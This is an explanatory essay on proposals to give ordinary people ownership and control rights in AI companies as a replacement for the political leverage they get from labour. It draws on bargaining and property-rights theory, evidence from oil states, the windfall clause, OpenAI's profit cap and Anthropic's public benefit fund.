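# Broad ownership of AI capital as a basis for political leverage

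## Why owning AI capital is proposed as a source of political power

Broad ownership of AI capital is a family of proposals that would make ordinary people part-owners of the companies and equipment that produce artificial intelligence. In some versions each citizen would hold shares personally; in others a public fund would hold them for the whole population. "Capital" here includes factories and data centres as well as money, a point on which the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* had to correct its own readers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.)

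One argument for spreading ownership of AI capital is that if AI takes over the work people are paid for, they will need another claim on the income it produces. Another is that ownership could give people political power. Governments and companies now depend on most people's work, which gives people leverage, or bargaining power, because refusing their demands can hurt a government or company. If AI did the work instead, governments and companies could refuse with little harm to themselves, but people might regain leverage by owning the AI.

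Two works explain how people could lose the leverage they have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss through the economy, culture and the state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future economy run on AI to countries that depend on oil revenue.

### Leverage from being needed

A strike is the clearest example of this mechanism. A factory owner loses output every day the workers stay out, and at some point the losses exceed the cost of the pay rise. This can work even if the owner is unkind, but only if the owner can't replace the strikers with other people or machines.

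Workers usually don't have to strike, because being able to leave gives them the same leverage. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley, where companies short of engineers competed for them with large salaries, stock options, free meals and a laundry service. The laundry service probably added little revenue, but it kept engineers from going to a competitor.

A government that lives on taxes similarly depends on its people. It can only tax what they produce, so schools, roads and reliable courts help it raise revenue, and it collects most of its money because people comply without force. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the work of Charles Tilly, a scholar of how states form, trace much of modern representative government to this dependence. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and over time they extended schooling and political rights to get them.

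Military service also matters because a ruler who needs a large, willing army cannot badly mistreat the population it comes from, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Drago and Laine use an example from some three thousand years ago, taken from the study *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could arm itself with it, and that elite dominated. Ironworking later made it possible to arm whole infantry armies. As more people were armed, power spread and economic inequality fell.

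### The argument that AI would remove it

People would still have the vote, whatever happened to their jobs. Why, then, would losing the jobs cost them political power? Kulveit and colleagues answer with an argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two forces keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. And the systems cannot run without human labour and thought, a constraint that is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.
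3. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both forces weaken. A union whose members have AI substitutes has less to threaten with, and a consumer without wages has less to spend.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that favour replacing more of them.
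6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states.

The claim about government follows from the third step. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, they also generate most of its tax revenue, and the government gains little by keeping its people educated and productive. AI can also do much of the work of police and soldiers, which removes the risk that they refuse orders or side with a revolt. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring the results or rolling back civil liberties between elections.

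Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sending everyone a payment, could make the political problem worse. They argue that citizens have economic influence over a government that depends on their taxes. If the government handed out AI-generated wealth instead, citizens would lose that influence and come to depend on the state, giving it economic leverage over them. This is the main reason someone worried about power as well as poverty might want people to own a share of the AI capital itself.

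The steps in the argument about wages and strikes are fairly hard to dispute if AI really does replace most labour. The step about voting is much less secure. Elections have survived large changes in who does the work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* does not measure how far democratic accountability rests on economic dependence. Its support for this step is a historical story and one kind of existing state in which the dependence is already weak.

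### The evidence from oil states

A rentier state lives mainly on rents, meaning income from controlling a resource such as oil, and much less on taxing what its people produce. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani argued in the 1980s that a government that doesn't tax its people gives them less reason to engage in politics, and that it can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

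Drago and Laine build their argument on this research. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Oil weakens the first reason. Many resource-rich countries have done worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. The "intelligence curse" is the same set of incentives with AI in place of oil. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. They also doubt that a universal income funded by taxes on AI companies would last, because a state that taxed them could fall behind its rivals.

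They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Norway, with a share close to Congo's, is one of the best-governed countries in the world, while nearly three-quarters of people in Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The share of revenue that comes from a resource therefore cannot alone explain how well a government serves its people.

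A comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea supports the same conclusion. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person per year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, from whom Drago and Laine take the comparison, argue that rulers who credibly feared revolt built welfare states, while those who did not kept the money. Drago and Laine accept this finding but doubt that it offers much comfort, because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolt far less threatening to a government.

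Researchers have long disputed whether oil weakens democracy. In a 2001 comparison of many countries, Michael Ross argued that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that countries that differ in oil also differ in many other ways. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the damage began around the end of the 1970s, after governments had taken over the oil industry from foreign companies and begun to keep the profits. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic were unaffected.

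Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press, when it discovered oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the slogan makes. Income that doesn't depend on citizens is dangerous where institutions are already weak, but strong institutions have withstood it. This is only mildly reassuring for established democracies, because Norway still depended on its people. The state got 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and the country still needed teachers, engineers and soldiers. No oil state has been able to do without its people, so none shows what would happen if a state could. Drago and Laine treat incentives as a strong long-run influence that doesn't make the outcome inevitable,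 since cultures and institutions are slow to change.

### What a share gives its owner

Whether people can get leverage from owning companies depends on what ownership involves. Suppose a small robotics company called Larch has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 600, and 400 residents of the town where Larch has its workshop hold one each.

This year Larch makes a profit of $200,000 and pays out half of it as a dividend of $100 per share. Each resident gets $100 and the founder gets $60,000. If someone bought the whole company for $5 million, shareholders would get $5,000 per share. These claims on profits and on the proceeds of a sale are called **cash-flow rights**.

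Shares usually carry votes too. Larch's shareholders elect a board of five directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve major decisions and set how much of the profit to pay out. The rights to vote, to appoint directors or to veto a decision are **control rights**. If a majority of votes decides each seat, the founder fills all five, and the residents choose no directors despite collecting 40 percent of the dividends. If the residents want Larch to keep the workshop in town and the founder would rather move it, they can ask, but the founder loses nothing by refusing. Their income isn't entirely safe either, because the founder's directors can decide next year to reinvest all the profit and pay no dividend.

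Voting rights and dividend rights can be separated. A company's **charter**, its founding legal document, can divide the shares into **classes** with different rights. If Larch's charter gave the residents' shares three votes each, the residents would have 1,200 votes against the founder's 600. Voting together, they could elect the whole board but would still receive only 40 percent of the dividends. The charter could also give their shares no votes without changing their dividends, or limit their control to a single right, such as a veto over moving the workshop.

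A scheme that hands everyone shares in AI companies could therefore make people richer while leaving them in the position of Larch's townspeople.

### Who earns and who owns now

Workers still receive more than half of what American businesses produce, but the usual measure of their portion, the labour share, is falling. This is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8 percent for nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Scheid (2026) gives an average of 62.4 percent for the 1980s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020. The share did not recover in the third quarter of 2026, when it was 1.6 percent (a little under one percentage point)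 lower than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

A broader measure, which also includes government and non-profit employers, shows a similar pattern. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all income earned in the US economy in the third quarter, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau's percentage differs partly because it counts an estimated wage for self-employed people and leaves out government, non-profits and households.

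Most of the fall since 2000 came before AI could do much office work, so these numbers don't show that the intelligence curse has arrived. Gulf Daily News attributes the long decline to weaker unions and manufacturing moving abroad, and later to automation and possibly AI. Politics can also reduce workers' leverage without any change in technology. American workers held 30 percent fewer federally supervised union elections in 2025 than in 2024, a drop that Popular Information connects to the Trump administration's weakening of the agency that oversees them.

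Employers also still need people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted slightly more total hours worked outside farming in mid-2026 than a year before, and International Business Times reported in early December that new unemployment claims were at their lowest in decades. Workers can receive a smaller share of a growing economy without their pay falling, although hourly pay after inflation fell 0.1 percent over the year to mid-2026. A general strike would still bring the country to a halt. The argument that workers will lose leverage is about a future in which a strike would no longer do that, and that future may come late or only partly come about.

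Shares are spread far less evenly than wages. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, the richest tenth of American households have in recent years held roughly 90 percent of the company shares and mutual funds that households own, and the poorer half about 1 percent. Workplace pensions, which those accounts list separately, spread ownership somewhat more widely, but the pension fund usually casts the shareholder votes rather than the worker. If income keeps moving from wages to profits and shareholding stays as it is, most people will lose their leverage over employers and gain very little influence over companies as shareholders.

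### From work to ownership

The proposal is to spread ownership of AI capital widely before AI replaces too much human labour. As owners, citizens could replace a company's directors, block its sale or refuse consent to a change in its charter. These powers would take the place of workers' ability to stop a company by withholding their labour. If the government came to rely on taxing AI capital instead of wages, citizens would also own part of what it taxed.

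There are several ways to create such a stake. An AI company could promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. A government could build up a public fund that buys shares or receives them as gifts, or pass a law requiring companies to hand over shares. Citizens could also each receive shares directly. All of these can provide income, but only some provide voting rights, and a basic windfall clause does not.

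Neither of the works that make the case about lost leverage focuses on share ownership. Drago and Laine propose averting AI catastrophes, diffusing AI so that ordinary people control their own systems, and democratizing institutions. Kulveit and colleagues list taxes on AI revenue and faster, more representative democratic processes among many partial measures, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They also describe "relative disempowerment", a future in which people live well on capital income, government payments or both, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and humans lose influence. Some critics go further and argue that ownership itself would not outlast the need for labour. But even if property rights held, people who owned AI shares and had no say over the companies would fit the description of relative disempowerment, so a scheme meant to replace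 the leverage people get from work has to give them control rights as well as dividends.

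## Stating what the ownership must let people do

Designers of an ownership scheme first have to decide what it should achieve. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) judge schemes by inequality of income and wealth. They compare basic incomes, grants of capital, robot permits and a range of taxes. They conclude that if AI took over all essential work, the surest ways to reduce inequality would be either to give everyone capital or to tax capital and give everyone an income. In their framework, inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect a given part of the profits. But which of them collects it could matter a great deal for who runs the country.

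A scheme meant to replace workers' leverage needs another measure, which is what its beneficiaries could get an unwilling company or government to do.

### Leverage as a bargain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave economists a standard way to predict how two sides will divide what they gain by cooperating. One of his examples was an employer negotiating with a union. The calculation starts from what each side would get if they failed to agree, which economists now call its **disagreement payoff**. The two sides then choose the deal that makes the product of their gains over those payoffs as large as possible. When they are dividing money, this usually means splitting the gain equally.

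Suppose a firm and its workers can earn 100 together, and neither can earn anything alone. If they split the gain from an agreement equally, each side gets 50. Then the firm installs AI that lets it earn 95 without the workers. An agreement now adds only 5, so the firm gets 95 plus half of the 5, or 97.5, and the workers get 2.5. The workers do their jobs as well as before, but the firm now loses only 2.5 if talks break down, instead of 50.

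Nash assumed equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences. Economists also disagree about how to treat an alternative like the firm's AI. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that an alternative changes the deal only if a bargainer would really take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. Under this rule, the workers would keep 50 until the firm could earn more than 50 alone. They would then lose a dollar for every extra dollar the firm could earn without them, so they would get 5 if it could earn 95. They would lose leverage later and more suddenly than under Nash's rule, but would end up with very little under either.

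### A cancellable payment and a veto

Now suppose the workers receive 20 percent of the firm's profits, but the firm can cancel the arrangement. If talks break down, the firm cancels it and keeps the whole 95. The disagreement payoffs are the same as before, so the workers still get 2.5 in total. A generous firm might go on paying the 20 percent, but the workers couldn't force it to.

Now suppose the workers have a veto that the firm cannot remove, so it may not run its AI without their consent. If talks break down, the firm earns nothing. Both disagreement payoffs are zero again and the workers get 50, even though the firm needs their labour no more than before. They could also accept less money in exchange for something else, such as keeping a plant open.

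A profit share that the firm could not cancel would raise the workers' income without giving them more influence. If talks failed, the workers would collect 19, a fifth of 95, and the firm would keep 76. An agreement would add 5, split equally, so the workers would finish with 21.5 and the firm with 78.5. But the workers would get the 19 whatever they did, and the firm would still lose only 2.5 if talks failed.

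| What the workers have | Firm gets if talks fail | Workers get if talks fail | Workers get if talks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour the firm cannot do without | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Labour that AI can mostly replace | 95 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Replaceable labour and a 20% profit share the firm can cancel | 95 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Replaceable labour and a 20% profit share the firm cannot cancel | 76 | 19 | 21.5 |
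| Replaceable labour and a permanent veto over running the AI | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The veto is worth so much because it covers everything the AI earns. If it covered only moving the head office, and the move was worth 10 to the firm, the workers could block the move or charge about 5 for allowing it, but the firm could ignore them on everything else.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this kind of model to humanity's dealings with AI systems, or with the people who control them. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement payoff, which is what they would get without a deal. This can be less than they had before AI if they lose land or energy to it. Unless the other side cares about them, people stay as well off as before only if the other side depends on something they supply, or if they can impose costs on it that are large compared with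 what AI can produce. A fixed cost, such as the damage from a day of protests, matters less as AI produces more, but a veto over running an AI company would become more valuable as the company grew, provided someone enforced it.

### Why a written promise is not enough

A company could instead promise in a contract to do what people want, without giving them any control, but nobody can list every future decision. Suppose Larch, the robotics company in the earlier example, promised the town in writing that it would keep its workshop there. The founder could leave the workshop open, move all but three of its jobs elsewhere and still keep the promise.

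Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, treat ownership as the possession of residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves out. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether it happens.

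Suppose the second run would earn 10. The two sides will probably agree to print it whoever owns the press, because both can gain. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so can demand about 5 for agreeing. If the publisher owns the press, the printer loses most of that leverage, because the publisher can hire someone else to run it. In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership adds to bargaining power only by improving what the owner gets when talks fail. The workers' veto had a similar effect, but by reducing what the firm would get if talks failed.

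*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as only the right to keep others from using an asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it, and the owner of an AI company would decide who may use its models and data centres. Cash-flow rights don't require this power because, as Hart and Moore point out, one firm can buy part of another's profits by contract.

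Reinvesting the profit, as Larch's founder could, is only one way to deprive people of a dividend. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes an investor who has been promised a share of a coal mine's future profit. The manager can use the money to pay herself a large salary, but an investor with votes could stop her. Likewise, even if the firm in the bargaining example couldn't cancel the workers' 20 percent share, it could shrink the profit that the share is drawn from.

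Legal control has limits too. Hart points out that buying the mine would achieve little if only the current manager could run it, because she could demand a huge raise for following orders. Citizens who owned an AI company would have the same problem if only its current engineers could operate its systems.

Giving people control can also discourage others from investing. Hart and Moore imagine a chef on a yacht who could spend 100 learning a cuisine that a rich customer would value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. Split three ways, the 240 gives him only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 with the customer alone and gets 120, so he learns it.

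Their model therefore implies that no more than one party should have a veto over the same asset. This result concerns investment in skills, and they note it may not hold for physical assets such as AI companies' data centres. Still, investors who expected to bargain with several veto holders might build less. This is a reason for citizens to hold one veto jointly and limit it to the decisions they care about most.

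Control can also depend on circumstances. Hart cites research on venture capital contracts, which often give investors control of a start-up if its earnings fall below a set level and leave the founders with more control if it does well. A public scheme could give citizens a veto once a company has replaced a certain number of jobs.

### Selling shares and voting them

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit gave Silicon Valley's engineers their leverage, but when a shareholder sells, someone else buys the shares and the company keeps its money and machines.

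*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them, in a model of companies that can pay to stop polluting. If enough shareholders sell, the share price falls and some managers clean up to restore it. But investors who don't care about pollution buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall.

In the model, voting works better if most shareholders care even slightly about other people. Suppose cleaning up would cost a company $10 million and spare others $30 million of harm. A shareholder with a millionth of the company would lose $10 if the vote passed, while society would gain a net $20 million. If she valued each dollar gained by others at a thousandth of a cent, she would count that gain as worth $200 and vote in favour.

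If most shareholders were completely selfish, voting would do nothing about the pollution and selling would be more effective. The model also starts with a binding vote on the question, but real shareholders first have to get a proposal onto the ballot. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive and that small investors have little reason to pay for it. Some companies' share structures also let founders outvote everyone else.

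Selling is a particular risk for a scheme that gives people shares in AI companies. A citizen who sells receives cash once and passes any vote to the buyer. If most citizens sold, the buyers would gain the control that the scheme was meant to spread.

### The five questions

These arguments lead to five questions about any proposed stake:

1. **Does the stake pay?** A share in a company that never distributes its profits may provide no income for decades.
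2. **Does it carry votes that can change an outcome?** The votes of Larch's residents can't, because the founder has more. A veto or a right to appoint directors can count for more than a large number of ordinary votes.
3. **Can the beneficiaries direct those votes?** If a fund holds the shares, its managers may vote as they like.
4. **Can anyone cancel, dilute or sell the stake?** A company dilutes a stake by issuing new shares to other people, which leaves each old share with a smaller part of the whole.
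5. **Who would enforce it?** A veto is useful only if a court or another body would stop a company that ignored it, and would still do so when nobody needed the owners' labour.

Suppose a government taxes AI companies and sends every adult $1,000 a month. This dividend could lift many people out of poverty, but it carries no votes in the companies, so recipients can't direct them. Recipients can't lose the income by selling shares, because they have none, but a new majority in the legislature could cut the payment. A court could order the government to pay what the law promised, but it usually couldn't stop the legislature from changing the law. A constitutional guarantee would make the money safer but would still give recipients no say over the companies.

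### Income as a form of power

*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law paper on liability for AI agents, offers a reason not to expect a dividend to provide political leverage. It treats lost income as a problem for redistribution and other kinds of disempowerment as a problem for politics. The paper argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, so they don't need a second source of power from the companies. That is a good answer as long as governments obey election results. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would have less reason to do so once they no longer depended on their citizens.

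Income can also give people power directly, because it lets them hold out longer. In Mohseni's model, the side with more bargaining power gets a larger share of the gains, and patience can add to that power. Suppose the workers in the example have their veto but no savings, and have to settle so quickly that the firm takes 80 of the 100. If a dividend let them wait as long as the firm can, their share could rise from 20 to 50. Without the veto, only 5 would be at stake, so they could get no more than 5 however long they held out.

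People can also use their dividends to organise. If a million people each gave $5 a month, they would raise $60 million a year for organisers, lawyers and political donations. They could use it to campaign for the control rights that the dividends don't give them, although a large AI company could afford to spend far more against them.

People without control can even pay for a particular decision. Hart notes that this works only if they have enough money. Dividends could supply it. Larch's 400 residents receive $40,000 a year between them. If moving the workshop would earn the founder an extra $30,000 a year, they could pay him that much to leave it where it is. With a veto, they could keep it there without giving up three-quarters of their dividends.

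The power an income gives people also depends on who can stop it. People who campaign against the government that pays their dividend may lose future payments, but the government would find it harder to take back money they had already saved. A dividend large enough to save from would therefore give them more independence than one that only covered the rent.

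## Obtaining a stake by promise or donation

An AI company can give the public a stake without waiting for a law, either by promising part of its future profits or by donating shares. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made such a promise in 2019 and dropped it in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put shares into its own fund in 2026. The most detailed proposal is the windfall clause, which no leading AI company is known to have signed.

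### How a windfall clause would work

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019; expanded into a longer report in 2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of any profits too large to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. Companies would sign voluntarily, before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The money would go to what *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) calls a distributor, which could make grants to charities, invest in infrastructure or pass funds to governments.

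The payment would rise in steps, like an income tax. Each step depends on how a company's annual profit compares with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which is now roughly $120 trillion. At the proposed rates, a company that made a profit of $2 trillion would owe $170.8 billion:

| Part of the annual profit | As a share of world output | Rate | Owed on a $2 trillion profit |
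|---|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above $12 trillion | Over 10% | 50% | $0 |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output of $268 trillion. The company would owe $488 billion and keep about 90 percent of its profit. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, the payment would come to about $60 each.

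The steps move with the world economy because the clause targets companies that take an exceptional share of it. Economic growth can therefore greatly reduce the payment. If AI doubled world output to $240 trillion and the company still earned $2 trillion, it would owe only $17.6 billion.

The payment also depends on how many companies share the profits. A single company earning $10 trillion would owe about $1.77 trillion. Ten companies earning $1 trillion each would owe $88 billion between them, about a twentieth as much, although they would have replaced just as many workers. The clause works best if one company wins the AI race, and would raise far less if several kept competing.

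Today's AI developers earn far too little to owe a first payment. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, so the company would owe nothing even if it had no costs. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits any company has reported. With the steps at their current levels, a profit of that size would require a donation of about $410 million.

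### Why a company might sign

A company that signs early promises money it will probably never earn. In return it gets goodwill from the public, from governments that might otherwise regulate it more harshly, and from employees who want their work to benefit everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues also hope that each signature would strengthen a norm of developing AI for the common good.

They estimate the cost for a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and owing $488 billion every year afterwards. Money owed so far in the future counts for much less today, and there is a 99 percent chance of owing nothing. They put the expected cost at $649 million in 2019, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (At a discount rate of exactly 10 percent, the figure comes out nearer $1 billion, which doesn't change the argument.)

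This estimate also supports their legal argument. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising away hundreds of billions of dollars. But courts usually defer to directors' business judgment, and they have allowed charitable gifts on the theory that they benefit the company. Courts also judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, which would be an absurd salary for the head of a company that size, but they were a reasonable reward when nobody knew how large Facebook would become.

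The argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, so the companies most likely to earn one may be the hardest to persuade. By the same method, a company with a 20 percent chance of the windfall would face an expected cost of about $13 billion, and more if it expected the profits before 2060. Its shareholders would have better grounds to object, and its directors would have more to lose by signing.

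Governments could tax the profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. They still see two advantages in the clause. It requires the consent of individual companies, which may be easier to get than a political majority, and it could pay people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. A worker in Kenya who lost her job to an American company's AI could benefit from the clause but would probably get nothing from an American tax. The clause might also excuse a company from paying if its taxes and donations together passed a set limit, so a later tax could replace some of the donation instead of adding to it.

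### Collecting from a very powerful company

A company that reached the 20 percent rate would be earning more each year than all but about twenty countries produce, so it is unclear whether anyone could force it to pay.

The company might be able to pay less without openly breaking its promise. It could book profits in a sister company that had never signed, or split itself into several companies whose profits were each too low for the higher rates. It could also spend the money on data centres before the money counted as profit, much as the manager in Hart's coal mine example could spend it on her own salary. O'Keefe and colleagues think that careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this.

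Open refusal is harder to deal with. A court could order the company to pay and authorise the seizure of its assets, but officials would have to carry out the order. A government that relied on the company for tax revenue, or used its AI to run ministries and the army, might not enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably can't solve this problem alone. If nobody can enforce the promise, it is as weak as the cancellable profit share in the bargaining example.

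The design does make cheating easier to notice and somewhat less attractive. Companies start paying well before they reach windfall profits, partly so that everyone can see whether the clause works. A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion. If it refused, governments would have a warning while they were still strong enough to tax it, regulate it or break it up, though they would still have to act on it. Because the top rate is 50 percent, a company always gains by earning more, which reduces the temptation to hide profits.

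### How long OpenAI's profit cap lasted

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors and kept the nonprofit in charge of it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

Like a windfall clause, the cap promised the public a large share only if the company became extraordinarily profitable. It was stronger in one respect, because the nonprofit was due everything above the cap instead of a fraction. OpenAI had also written the cap into its agreements with investors, so they accepted it when they invested.

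OpenAI's profit cap lasted about six years. In May 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors had also pressed for ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that was leading a $40 billion funding round, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This gave SoftBank leverage that the cap's future beneficiaries lacked, because they had nothing to withhold from OpenAI.

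OpenAI completed the change, called a recapitalisation, in October 2025. Investors received shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions on safety and governance and let the change go ahead.

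The Foundation may do better or worse under the new arrangement, depending on how much OpenAI pays out. If the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing from the first trillion dollars of payouts and everything after that. With 26 percent of the shares, it would get $260 billion of the first trillion. The old arrangement would have paid it more only if total payouts passed about $1.35 trillion. If they reached $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $1.3 trillion from its present shares. That gap could narrow if the Foundation gets the extra shares it has a right to, or widen if OpenAI sells new shares to other investors.

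OpenAI therefore exchanged a claim on extreme profits for one that is valuable now. The public may gain if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company. The public would lose most if AI replaced much human labour and OpenAI collected much of the proceeds, the case the profit cap was meant for.

This was one company's promise, and the new stake may turn out to be worth more. Still, the case shows that a company can drop a promise long before it is powerful enough to defy a court. OpenAI renegotiated with its investors and regulators without having to break the law or hide profits, and the people who were supposed to benefit had no vote on the result.

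### OpenAI's offer to the US government

Donated shares avoid part of this problem because the recipient owns something from the start. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and share the returns with citizens. OpenAI's approach relies on companies to volunteer shares, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would obtain them by law. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year and might donate 1 to 5 percent of its shares so that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for the fund.

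Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, reported in June that the two sides had not settled the details. By July OpenAI had proposed a stake of 5 percent, but the government still owned no stake, and *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the talks as early.

For every $1 trillion that OpenAI is worth, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each person in the United States. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value annually could send each person about $6 a year. Several companies would have to donate, or their shares would have to rise enormously, before the fund could replace a noticeable part of anyone's wages.

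The stake could matter more for control if the shares carry votes and citizens can direct those votes, by instruction or through elections. The two sides had not yet agreed on the terms.

Government ownership can also complicate regulation. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, points to possible conflicts of interest. Officials who imposed a costly safety rule on OpenAI would reduce the value of the government's own shares. Some critics also suspect that companies donate shares to buy political protection. Income from the shares would also slightly reduce the government's dependence on taxpayers, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve.

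In October 2025, Anthropic listed government wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to fast and severe economic disruption from AI. A government could choose which companies to invest in and might buy their shares, so the fund would not depend on gifts. A year later, Anthropic set up a fund that the company itself owns.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) announced that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem it could address.

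Anthropic's stockholders had not yet approved the plan on October 21, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on it. They presumably did so in the following weeks, because by November 19 the company had made the contribution that depended on their approval. The fund received 846,840,960 non-voting shares, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), an article on Anthropic's final prospectus. At the public offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), the fund's stake was worth about $70 billion.

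That is a large sum for a targeted programme. It could pay a million displaced workers $14,000 a year for five years, if the fund could sell its shares at that price. It would amount to a one-time payment of about $200 each if spread over the whole American population.

The first increase becomes possible at $124.50 a share, which is 50 percent above the offer price, and the second at $186.75. For each increase, the shares must close above the target on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average closing price over the last ten days must also be above it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, so the shares would have to rise another 40 percent to reach the first target.

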